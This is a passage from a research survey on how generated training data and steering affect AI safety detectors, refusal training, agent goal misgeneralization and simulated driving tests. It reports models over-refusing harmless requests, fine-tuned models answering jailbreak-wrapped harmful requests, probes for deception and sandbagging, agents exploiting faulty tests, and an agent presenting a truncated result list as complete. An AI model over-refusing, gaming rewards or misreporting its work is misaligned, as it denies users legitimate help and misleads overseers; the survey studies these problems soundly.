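The evidence that diversity improves the choice is modest. For unfaithfulness, the harmonic mean of success and coherence had a correlation of −0.05 with the detector's score. Adding diversity raised the correlation to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on how diversity was measured. But coherence alone had a correlation of 0.60, so a developer would have done better to ignore success and diversity. For sycophancy, adding diversity changed the correlation from 0.38 to between 0.35 and 0.43. The score combining all three measures did better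 in the single-layer tests, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65, but those tests covered only one concept and one method.

These correlations cannot isolate the effect of diversity, because changing λ also changes success, coherence and answer length. A detector could learn to use length as a shortcut. The results come from one model family, with only 28 settings per concept.

The benefit of steering also depends on what data a developer already has. When Deshpande and colleagues added steered answers to the original bad ones instead of replacing them, even poor steering gave scores close to those from the original data. Steering is therefore most useful to developers with only a few real examples. They could instead train a detector on those examples, but the study does not compare steering with training on the 128 real bad answers used to find the direction.

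### Unusual kinds of bad answer

Deshpande and colleagues did not test rare subtypes separately, and there are reasons to expect steering to miss them. Suppose 1% of unfaithful answers misread a table in the document, while the rest add unsupported claims. A random set of 128 pairs has a 28% chance of including no misreadings. If it includes one, that pair contributes only 1/128 of the average difference, so the steering direction mostly represents the more common error. If a detector that had ranked these misreadings perfectly began ranking them at random, its overall AUROC would fall by only 0.005.

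Research on lie detection suggests that such gaps matter. According to the AI company Anthropic, *Liars' Bench* (2025) found that detectors trained on some types of lie fail on others. One possible cause is that the monitored model would not have told the training lies on its own.

*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* compared ways of collecting training examples for probes, which are detectors that read a model's hidden states instead of its text. According to Papernotes' summary, probes worked well on new kinds of data when the behavior was evident in the text, but were much less reliable for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), which depend on the model's intentions. A developer therefore needs to test a detector on kinds of bad answer that were absent from its training data, preferably using real ones.

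### When more varied sources make a model less safe

Drawing generated data from several models does not reliably make the trained model safer, although it is a common way to add variety. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3.1 on answers to about 13,500 ordinary questions. The answers came from people, from one Llama model, or from four models of similar size. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so they then sent the fine-tuned models harmful requests, some wrapped in text designed to get around refusals.

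The table shows how often the 70-billion-parameter model gave seriously harmful answers to these disguised requests. Before fine-tuning, it did so 14% of the time.

| Size of the models that wrote the training answers | One source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Small (about 7–10 billion parameters) | 64% | 40% |
| Medium (about 70–120 billion) | 22% | 29% |
| Large (over 400 billion, or undisclosed) | 30% | 51% |

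Variety reduced the harm when the sources were small and increased it when they were medium or large. The 8-billion-parameter model, which learned only from small sources, gave harmful answers 59% of the time with variety and 66% without it. The size of the trained model alone cannot explain the reversal, because the same 70-billion-parameter model improved with varied small sources and got worse with varied large ones.

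Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models have different safety rules, so mixing their answers sends conflicting signals, but the experiment did not test this. The sources also differed in writing style and safety training, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of variety. It used a language model to rate harm.

The results for human-written answers also suggest that varied training data doesn't keep a model safe. These answers had the most varied wording, but the 8-billion-parameter model trained on them gave seriously harmful answers to 47% of the undisguised requests, compared with 4% or less after training on generated answers. Varied sources did help the same model predict human writing, which it did better after learning from four models than from one. A model can therefore keep a broad command of language while becoming less cautious.

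### Refusals that all begin the same way

Safety training can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. In many training sets, the harmful requests vary widely while the refusals all start with a stock apology. The easiest pattern for a model to learn may then be to give the apology whenever a request contains certain alarming words.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this by changing only the refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests with refusals. They then tested the model on harmful requests and on harmless ones with alarming words, such as a question about where to "shoot" a good photo.

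| What each training refusal contained | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered (two tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% | 2% and 4% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then a reason | 55% | 2% and 2% |
| A reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| A reason that names the request | 80% | 4% and 5% |

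Rewording the refusal raised the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 39% to 55%, with no increase in harmful answers. This is the clearest evidence that repetition itself causes false refusals. Repeating "Thank you for asking!" caused almost as many false refusals as repeating an apology, which supports the same conclusion.

Repetition is only part of the cause, since varied refusals closed just half the gap between the stock refusal and no refusal sentence. Position also mattered, as moving the stock refusal to the end of the response raised the share of harmless requests answered to 60%. The reasons probably help because they connect the refusal to what the person asked for. Kim and Kim judged the words that influenced the model to be meaningful in over 97% of cases after training on reasons alone, but in only about 10% after training with the stock refusal.

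In another experiment, Kim and Kim put the stock refusal only in responses to requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%. The rate changed little for most other words, although the model answered fewer requests about money whichever word they chose. Each word had only 50 test requests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

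On average, removing the stock refusal hardly changed how well the model resisted disguised attacks. But the experiments started from models with no earlier safety training and used very few safety examples, so the effect in a commercial assistant could be smaller.

Real safety datasets are often this repetitive. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of different two-word sequences in the responses was 5%, 10% and 15% of the total number in three safety datasets, compared with 21% in general training data.

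They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different amounts of safety data. The false refusal rate rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with only safety data. This experiment changed the amount of safety data rather than its repetitiveness, so it is weaker evidence about repetition than the rewording test. Something else also caused many of the false refusals, since the rate was 63% without any safety data.

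Liu and colleagues report far fewer false refusals after adding a penalty during training, but they describe the penalty inconsistently. They write that it discourages the model's internal variation from concentrating in a few directions, while their formula rewards such concentration.

### Choosing varied attacks

The harmful requests in the training data also need variety, which different wording may not provide. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) collected 1,494 attack prompts from 32 papers and compared the hidden states the prompts produced in Mistral-7B. Attacks from different families often produced similar hidden states, so training on all of them may be redundant.

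Kang and colleagues then chose training attacks whose hidden states were far apart. A model trained on 100 of these attacks refused 498 of about 2,000 test attacks, compared with 461 for a model trained on 100 random ones. The advantage was small but appeared at every training size they tried. Adding examples had a much larger effect, with an increase from 50 to 60 random attacks tripling refusals from 125 to 376.

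### Requests that drop out of the training data

Many developers have a model write its own refusals, then use a second model to verify them. If the verifier rejects a response, developers usually drop the request from the training set too. This works like the filters on pretraining data and can remove the requests that most need a correct example.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured how many requests were lost when generating training data for a model that should refuse to write political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse about 40,000 manipulative requests and kept only the responses that a verifier recognized as refusals. After one attempt per request, 19.9% had no accepted refusal. Retrying the failures with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.2%.

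López-Ávila and colleagues suggest that the lost requests may be the hardest ones, although they did not test this. This is plausible because the model answered most of them even when told to refuse. If so, a modest overall loss could hide the loss of most examples of a rare kind, as with the threshold filter described earlier.

Attaching a general refusal, written for another request, to each request that failed takes less computation than retrying, which produces a refusal written for the request itself. Attaching general refusals restores the missing requests but repeats the same refusals, which experiments by Kim and Kim suggest is risky. López-Ávila and colleagues trained models on both kinds of repaired data but do not claim that either performs better.

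After training on data whose gaps had been filled by retries, the model refused 85% of manipulative political requests, up from 9%. Unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the model also refused 74% of harmless requests with alarming wording, up from 2%. The training set now covered almost every harmful request but contained no harmless ones.

Adding harmless examples corrected much of this over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of requests on the same subject, such as a factual question about a country's refugee policy and a demand for an argument condemning the officials who enforce it. In a separate test, they added about 5,000 of the harmless requests, with answers, to refusal data from single attempts. On new pairs, refusals of harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, while refusals of harmful requests fell from 92% to 88%.

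The source of the harmless answers mattered too. In another comparison, replacing answers from an outside dataset with verified answers from the model itself lowered false refusals from 15% to 5% but modestly increased unsafe responses. This suggests that more outside variety isn't always better. The experiments covered only political persuasion and mostly one model, so the right mixture for another subject could be different.

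## Whether agents fail in situations missing from training

Detectors and refusals deal with one message at a time, but an agent takes many actions, such as turns in a maze or commands on a computer, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning in simulated environments, where the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal. No set of training environments contains every situation an agent will meet later, and an agent can fail in a new situation for two reasons.

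An agent may be unable to handle a situation missing from its training. A delivery robot that has never encountered a revolving door may get stuck in front of one. The agent may instead pursue the wrong goal competently, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. If every training building had its mail room next to the elevator, a robot rewarded for reaching the mail room may have learned to go to the elevator. In a building with the mail room in the basement, it would cross the lobby without a mistake and leave the mail by the elevator.

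Better skills would help the robot at the revolving door but would not correct the other robot's goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, cite a warning from Ngo and colleagues that making agents more capable in new situations without fixing their goals could make outcomes worse. The agents would pursue the wrong goal more skillfully.

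### How rare a telling situation can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how often a training situation must appear for an agent to learn the right goal. They trained a simulated mouse in 13 × 13 mazes where about a quarter of the squares were walls. The mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese, and the reward counted for more the sooner it arrived.

In most of the training mazes, the cheese was in the top-left corner. In those mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same path, so the reward is the same for both goals. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is a distinguishing situation, one where the intended goal and a look-alike goal lead to different behavior.

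Two other environments worked the same way. In one, the cheese usually sat on a dish. In the other, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. The distinguishing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting more than it needed.

Ordinary training drew mazes at random from a fixed mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing mazes in this mix from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested each mouse on distinguishing mazes.

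| Environment | Look-alike goal | Distinguishing mazes | Share at which ordinary training succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | Many keys, few chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the mice still did well in ordinary mazes. In distinguishing mazes, they scored highly on the look-alike goal, so they could still navigate.

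The thresholds depend on the details of each task. In an earlier experiment with the video game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that a 2% share was enough. Training for much longer also made the mice slightly more robust in the dish environment. So 10% is not a general safety margin, but in two of these three environments a 1% share was too small for ordinary training.

### Why a good training score is not enough

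Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that a nearly perfect training score can hide the wrong goal. Their theorem uses four numbers, with the agent's total reward in each situation scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- α is the share of distinguishing situations in training.
- β is their share after deployment, which is larger.
- ε is the training error tolerance, or how far an agent's average reward may fall below the best possible when training stops.
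- C is a minimum loss. In every distinguishing situation, an agent can pursue the look-alike goal perfectly and lose more than C of the intended reward.

If α ≤ ε, some agent meets the training standard but pursues the look-alike goal perfectly after deployment. Its average reward in deployment is more than β × C below the best possible.

The proof follows from adding up the losses. An agent that always pursues the look-alike goal loses nothing in ordinary training situations. In distinguishing situations it loses at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. After deployment, it loses more than C in a fraction β of situations.

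For example, suppose 1% of training situations are distinguishing, the tolerance is 2%, and C is 0.5. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most one percentage point in training, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of situations in deployment are distinguishing, its average reward in deployment is more than 45 percentage points below the best possible.

The theorem shows only that training may produce such an agent. Another agent with the same training score could have learned to seek the cheese, and the theorem does not predict which of the two a neural network will become. The bad outcome does occur in the experiments, but they do not measure ε, so the 10% threshold is not an estimate of ε.

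Raising α above ε does not completely solve the problem. With α at 10% and ε at 2%, an agent could fail in a fifth of the distinguishing situations and still meet the standard. If some of those situations are unusual, such as ones with cheese behind a long detour, all of the agent's failures could occur in them.

### Searching for situations where an agent does badly

The alternative to a fixed mix is to search for situations that expose the agent's mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues search for situations with high regret, which is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret because it could have reached the cheese. If the cheese is walled off, regret is zero because no mouse could reach it. A search for the lowest rewards would select these unsolvable mazes, from which an agent learns nothing.

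In the ideal version, an adversary always chooses the mix of situations that gives the agent the highest regret, and training makes that worst-case regret as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of this optimum also falls at most ε short of the best possible reward after deployment, however common the distinguishing situations become. This holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment mix during training, so the agent's regret on that mix cannot exceed the worst-case regret.

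This guarantee requires an adversary that can produce the relevant situations and find the worst ones, and a reward that is correct in those situations. If the adversary is imperfect, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the adversary's error. The guarantee can also weaken when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

The experiments used two practical approximations. Prioritized level replay samples mazes from the ordinary mix, estimates the mouse's regret in each, and trains on a stored set of the highest-regret mazes. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored mazes and keeps the edited versions that give high regret.

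In the corner environment, every version of these methods succeeded when 1% of the training mazes were distinguishing mazes, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL did best when a separate program calculated the exact highest possible reward in each maze. With that calculation, it was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

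Most versions could not amplify distinguishing mazes that never appeared in the original mix. Prioritized replay can only repeat mazes it has already sampled, and the edits in the main ACCEL experiments moved walls and the mouse but never the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing mazes in the original mix. The search can therefore find a distinguishing situation that was initially absent if the generator can reach it through small changes to ordinary situations.

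The search can also pick the wrong situations if it underestimates regret. The best possible reward usually can't be calculated outside a simple maze, so in practice regret is estimated using the highest reward the agent has achieved so far in that situation. In the keys environment, distinguishing mazes had few chests, and the mouse rarely did well in them by luck. Its highest reward there was therefore low, which made its regret look small when it was actually large. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

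If nobody can produce distinguishing situations before deployment, a different safeguard is needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert what to do.

### What steering could do to these shares

Steering a generator of training environments toward typical examples could push distinguishing situations below the thresholds. The table below illustrates this with values calculated from the reweighting formula, not experimental results. As in the earlier example, ordinary situations score 0.9 on the wanted attribute and distinguishing ones 0.3.

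| Guidance strength s | Distinguishing share if it starts at 10% | Starting share needed to end at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 25% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 75% |

If the corner environment came from such a generator, a share just large enough for ordinary training to succeed would fall well below that level at s = 1. At s = 2, the regret-based methods might still work, since they all succeeded with a 1% share in that environment. At s = 3, only some of them might.

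Steering with the scores reversed would make situations that distinguish the two goals more common, but the developer has to know which feature separates the goals. For example, a developer would have reason to ask for cheese away from the corner only if they suspected that the mouse was learning to seek the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the shares directly, without a steered generator. None of the studies discussed here combines steering a generator, training an agent in the resulting environments and testing which goal the agent has learned.

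ADD, a method by Chung and colleagues (2024), comes closest. According to *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* (Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), ADD uses the agent's regret to guide a diffusion model, so that the model generates environments that are difficult but still learnable. This steers the model strongly toward the agent's weaknesses instead of typical cases.

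Yeo and colleagues propose a related loop for robots in homes. One language model studies a map of the robot's route and identifies weaknesses, such as passing too close to furniture. Another moves the furniture to make those weaknesses matter more. Yeo and colleagues have shown that the models can produce such rooms but have not yet trained a robot in them.

### When narrower training data helps

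Steering toward what an agent already tends to do can also improve the agent. One example comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of other agents without trying anything out, which is useful where experiments are slow or dangerous. But as the agent learns, it starts to prefer actions that the recordings rarely show, and it tends to overestimate how well those actions would work.

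One remedy is to learn a model of the environment and let the agent practice inside it. Such models usually predict one step at a time, and their errors build up, so developers often stop after about five steps. Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, instead trained a diffusion model on whole sequences of 16 steps. They then guided it toward the actions that the current agent would choose:

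new probability ∝ probability in the recordings × (probability that the agent would choose these actions)^s

This is again reweighting, with the new agent's preferences as the score. The formula would match that agent's behavior exactly only if it also divided by the probability that the recorded agents chose those actions. Jackson and colleagues leave out this division, partly because they do not know that probability. The omission favors actions that are plausible for both the recorded agents and the new one, which keeps the generated sequences close to what the diffusion model has learned.

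They tested two learning methods, TD3+BC and IQL, on simulated walking and running robots and on mazes. The researchers generated four datasets in sequence, training the agent for 250,000 steps on each and then using the improved agent to guide the generation of the next. The table gives the average final reward.

| Method and tasks | Original recordings | Generated, s = 0 | Generated, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
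| TD3+BC, robots | 44.5 | 41.1 | 49.5 |
| IQL, robots | 46.9 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| TD3+BC, mazes | 73.1 | 50.4 | 99.0 |
| IQL, mazes | 44.0 | 33.2 | 49.7 |

Guidance raised the average in every row, but by very different amounts. The maze results varied a lot between runs, and the gain for IQL over the original recordings could be due to chance. Scores on some tasks also fell. For example, IQL's score with one walking robot dropped from 81.7 on the recordings to 77.8 with guided data.

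On the robot tasks, the most consistent gains came from recordings of agents with mixed levels of skill. For a hopping robot, TD3+BC's score on this data rose from 58.6 to 91.9. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model can represent many ways of acting when its training data contain them, so guidance can select from a wider range. Narrowing the generated data may therefore work best when the original data are broad.

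Guidance helps here because an agent most needs practice in the situations its own choices create. Each new dataset changes with the agent, whereas a fixed image generator keeps producing the same narrow set. But the tests used the same robots and mazes as the recordings, so they do not show how the agents would handle anything new.

Jackson and colleagues report rewards only at s = 0 and s = 1, so the best strength is unknown. They measured the generated sequences at more values of s, and the probability that the agent would choose the generated actions rose steadily with s. At s = 1, the generated movements violated the simulator's physics less than those of a step-by-step model. Jackson and colleagues expect too much guidance to increase these violations when the agent differs greatly from the recorded ones. Rewards would then peak and fall as guidance increased, similar to the pattern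 for image classifiers.

#### Guiding the agent instead of its data

Later work applies guidance to the agent's own choice of actions. *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines two diffusion models that propose actions. One is fixed and explores widely, and the other learns to earn rewards. A weight w mixes the two, from pure exploration at w = 0 to pure reward-seeking at w = 1.

They prove that a higher w makes actions less varied if the reward-seeking model is a sharpened copy of the exploring one, with each action's probability raised to a power β above 1 and then rescaled. In the ideal mixture, the power is 1 + w(β − 1). With β = 3, an action with odds of 1 to 99 under pure exploration has odds of 1 to 9,801 at w = 0.5 and about 1 to 970,000 at w = 1.

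Ding and colleagues use the mixture to collect experience during training, then test the reward-seeking model alone. Adding the exploring model improved two learning methods on all five simulated robots. With one method, the average reward for a four-legged robot rose from −24 to 1,425. The final agent can therefore act narrowly if its training included a wide range of actions. This resembles the finding that preference-tuned models with narrow answers can still handle new material well.

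### Generated environments for language model agents

Language model agents book flights, search company records and write programs by calling software tools. Training them on real websites is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have other language models write simulated environments to train them in.

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent World Model, a system that generated 1,000 synthetic environments for training agents. Starting from 100 popular website names, a language model invents scenarios, such as an online shop. For each scenario, it then writes ten tasks, a database, tools that read and change the database, and code that helps check whether the agent completed the task. Wang and colleagues remove near-duplicate scenarios and limit the number from any one category.

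They measured variety in three ways. They converted each environment's description, database structure and tools into lists of numbers and calculated the average distance between these lists, which stayed stable as the collection grew. They counted distinct topics, and the number kept rising. They also searched for copied code and found no function repeated across environments and almost no overlap in tool names.

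All three measures compare the environments with one another, so they cannot detect a kind of situation that is missing from all of them. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out several such situations, including logging in, browsing for information and requests that the agent should refuse.

Other measures of variety are not much better developed. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), finds that researchers have good ways to check whether environments are correct, but that measuring their diversity, complexity and realism "remains under-researched".

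#### What transfers to unseen tasks

Training in generated environments improves agents on tasks outside those environments. Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on 526 of their environments, then tested them on three outside benchmarks. All three sizes improved on every benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of tool use, from 26.4% to 33.5% on simulated customer service, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on a set of tasks with real online tools.

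The gains were largest on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls and only 1.1 on those that need the most.

Training a 4-billion-parameter model on only 10 environments made it much worse, and Wang and colleagues think it overfitted to them. Training it on 100 environments instead improved it, and training it on 526 improved it further.

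But a single environment can be enough if it contains many different tasks. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 357-billion-parameter model in one simulated computer-parts company. Experts at Surge AI, which developed the simulation, wrote the tasks and grading criteria. After training on 1,000 tasks, the model completed 36.8% of new tasks in the same company, up from 25.4%. It also gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks. Ten of Wang and colleagues' environments contain at most 100 tasks, so the number of tasks may explain part of the difference in results, along with the much larger model and the expert-written grading criteria.

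In a third study, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the kinds of task in training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by typing computer commands. They sorted the tasks into eight domains and tested every model on about 300 new tasks from all eight.

| Domains in reinforcement learning | New tasks solved |
|---|---|
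| None (supervised training only) | 32.3% |
| 2 of 8 | 49.2% |
| 4 of 8 | 53.6% |
| 6 of 8 | 55.2% |
| All 8 | 53.9% |

Leaving out half of the eight domains barely reduced overall performance. A model trained only on debugging and system administration still improved from 45.5% to 57.6% on numerical tasks, compared with 69.7% after training on all eight. It also trained on fewer tasks, about 800 instead of roughly 3,500, so the missing domains may not be the only reason for its lower score.

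Yao and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly teaches general habits, such as not repeating a command that has failed, while earlier training supplies the specific skills. For that earlier stage, they compared two sets of 13,600 worked examples, one covering a narrow range of skills and the other a broad range. Models trained on the two sets performed about equally well at first, but after the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on the broad set was clearly better. A developer who tests only before reinforcement learning could miss the disadvantage of narrow data.

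#### Discarding or repairing faulty environments

Generated environments often contain mistakes, such as a task that nobody can complete or a test that accepts a wrong answer. These mistakes also make the reward unreliable, which violates a condition of the regret guarantee. An agent that learns to exploit a faulty test is doing what it was rewarded for, so training it on more distinguishing situations with the same fault would not help.

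Yao and colleagues found at least one quality problem in more than 60% of the tasks in TMax, a public collection of about 15,000. They discarded those tasks, then discarded any remaining task that a strong model failed in both of two attempts, which left fewer than 30% of the collection. For models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, training on the remaining tasks improved scores by an average of 106% more on one benchmark and 30% more on another than training on the full collection did. The figures for the full collection come from its developers' report, and the two training setups differed slightly, so filtering may not account for the whole difference.

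So a smaller set with better rewards can work better than a larger, more varied one. But the second filter removes tasks that are too hard as well as faulty ones. If a rare kind of task is harder than the rest, the filter removes a larger share of its examples. The same can happen to difficult requests when a verifier checks refusals.

Repairing flawed generated websites instead of discarding them avoids some of this loss. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 websites in six fields, including banking and healthcare, and found that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks. Their system finds and corrects broken links, contradictory records and missing steps, which raised the share of tasks that could be completed to 94.8%.

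A small agent trained on the repaired sites completed 58.7% of tasks on new generated sites. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the check that each task is possible, the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%. They also report better results on three outside benchmarks.

Repairing faulty tasks instead of discarding them matters most for rare tasks if those are faulty more often. Suppose a rare kind makes up 1% of all tasks, and only a quarter of its tasks work, compared with half of the common ones. Discarding the faulty tasks cuts the rare kind's share to about 0.5%, while repairing them all keeps it at 1%.

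Wang and colleagues also compared agents trained on the same tasks and tools in two kinds of environment. One set trained in their coded environments, and the other in environments where a language model made up each tool's response. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 on BFCLv3 after training in coded environments and 52.5 after training with simulated responses, slightly below its score before training. Varied tasks therefore helped little when the environment responded unreliably.

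However, 74% or 83% of a sample of 100 coded environments contained bugs, depending on which language model inspected them, and these bugs blocked 12% to 14% of the tasks. Agents can evidently learn from buggy environments if most tasks still work.

#### Rare and hazardous situations

These studies mainly report success rates on ordinary tasks. None of them reports results separately for rare or hazardous situations, such as a request that would delete the wrong customer's records. The closest evidence concerns the refusals that Wang and colleagues left out. BFCLv3 has a hallucination category in which declining to call a tool can be the right response.

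| Model size (parameters) | Hallucination score before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| 8 billion | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| 14 billion | 77.9 | 78.4 |

Only the middle model got clearly worse, even though its overall score rose by 12 points. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was their reward for correctly formatted tool calls, which penalizes refusals. The reward may therefore explain the decline as much as the missing situations do. Leaving out refusals does not always do harm, since the other two models did not get clearly worse.

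A high score in this category can also be misleading. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a rival set of 191 generated environments scored 90.3 on hallucination, but its overall score fell from 53.8 to 36.8. This may be because the model had become less likely to use tools even when it should.

The theorem about training tolerance suggests why ordinary success rates are such weak evidence here. After training on all eight domains, Yao and colleagues' agent solved 53.9% of new tasks, although a strong model had solved each in at most two attempts. If the agent's training performance was similarly far from the best possible, the tolerance was much larger than 1%. An agent could then pursue the wrong goal every time in a case that occurs 1% of the time without standing out.

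When a language model agent fails, it can be hard to tell whether it lacked the ability or had learned the wrong goal. Mehta and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-5.2 had to find all of a product's orders from November. The search tool, which was limited to ten results at a time, returned exactly ten, going back only to November 18, and the model reported them as the full list. It may not have realized that results were missing, or it may have learned to produce answers that look complete. One test would be to tell the agent that more results exist. If it then retrieves them without being asked, it probably failed to notice they were missing, but if it still reports only the first ten, even though it can fetch the rest when told to, a wrong goal is more likely.

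## Steering toward dangerous events in driving simulation

Developers of self-driving cars deliberately steer simulated traffic toward crashes, which makes these rare events more common in the simulation. It remains uncertain which dangerous events the simulator produces and how their frequencies compare with those on real roads.

Recorded driving contains few near-collisions because drivers usually avoid them and researchers cannot safely stage them in real traffic. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper on a Waymo dataset for the estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time. At that rate, the 5.5 hours of street recordings in nuScenes, a widely used dataset from Boston and Singapore, would include less than six seconds of such interactions. Crashes are even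 rarer, and *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts their probability at between one in a billion and one in a million per time step.

### From ordinary traffic to a crash

A diffusion model of traffic generates the paths of several vehicles together instead of a picture. To get dangerous scenes from it, developers write a cost that is low when another vehicle comes into conflict with the tested car, then guide sampling toward low cost. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, give the ideal result of such guidance, which with s as the strength is

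guided probability ∝ probability under the traffic model × exp(−s × cost)

Steering toward dangerous events is reweighting again, with exp(−cost) as the score. Suppose a near-collision occurs in 1 of 100,000 scenes, and its cost is 5 lower than every other scene's. Its share rises to 0.15% at s = 1, 18% at s = 2 and 97% at s = 3.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *LD-Scene*, built a system of this kind. It takes two seconds of recorded traffic and generates the next six:

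1. The system chooses an attacker, normally the vehicle closest to the tested car.
2. A user describes the attack in words, such as overtaking and then colliding. The language model GPT-4o writes a matching cost function as computer code and corrects it if a trial run fails.
3. The diffusion model starts from noise in a compressed representation and removes it in 20 steps. At each step, a decoder turns the current estimate into vehicle paths, and the slope of the cost shifts the estimate toward a lower cost.
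4. The system generates ten candidates and keeps the one with the lowest cost.

The cost function has three parts. One draws the attacker toward the tested car, one keeps the attacker on the road and away from other vehicles, and one does the same for the rest of the traffic. A rule-based planner, software that chooses a car's path, controls the tested car during the simulation.

| Result | No guidance | Attack cost only | All three costs |
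|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker hits the tested car | 1.3% | 39.7% | 40.8% |
| Attacker leaves the road | 11.4% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Attacker hits another vehicle | 6.1% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Other vehicles leave the road | 20.2% | 19.6% | 18.0% |

Guidance made crashes with the tested car 32 times as frequent and hardly changed measured realism. But realism was already poor without guidance, since about one attacker in nine drove off the road.

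The effect of guidance on variety is unknown. Peng and colleagues measure variety by how far apart the vehicles end up in different versions of a scene. They report 63.6 meters with guidance and no figure without it. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a related paper with the same first author, reports 10.3 meters for a similar model without guidance and no figure with it. The two numbers come from different models and perhaps different vehicles, so the gap between them does not show that guidance increased variety.

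### More crashes, less realistic driving

In *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) varied guidance strength more directly. Their simulation runs in a closed loop, so the vehicles keep replanning as they respond to each other. The researchers raised the weight on pursuing the tested car and the size of each guidance step together, and ran the same 100 scenes each time.

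| Pursuit weight | Crashes with the tested car | Attackers off the road | Distance from real motion | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 | 4.2 m/s |
| 30 | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 | 6.1 m/s |
| 60 | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 | 7.8 m/s |

The fourth column compares the vehicles' acceleration, and how abruptly it changes, with recorded driving. Each increase in guidance strength raised the crash rate by 14 or 15 percentage points. The first increase raised the rate of off-road driving by 1.1 points and the second by 1.9, so realism may decline faster as guidance gets stronger, though differences this small could be due to chance.

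The tested car must also be able to avoid the crash in a dangerous scene, because failing an impossible test reveals no weakness in its planner. Pal and colleagues found that a cost function aimed at the car's current position often produced abrupt or unavoidable collisions. They aimed it instead at the car's expected position a moment later, which gave the planner more time to react.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem. Some systems generate the attack and the tested car's safe response together, under one combined cost. The part of the cost that protects the tested car can then push the attacker away and cancel the attack. The researchers' system avoids this by fixing the attack first, against a car that does not react, and then working out a response. When they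 let the protective part of the cost move the attacker, the share of valid scenes fell from 71% to 1%. Their system uses optimization to edit scenes from a diffusion model and does not guide the sampling itself.

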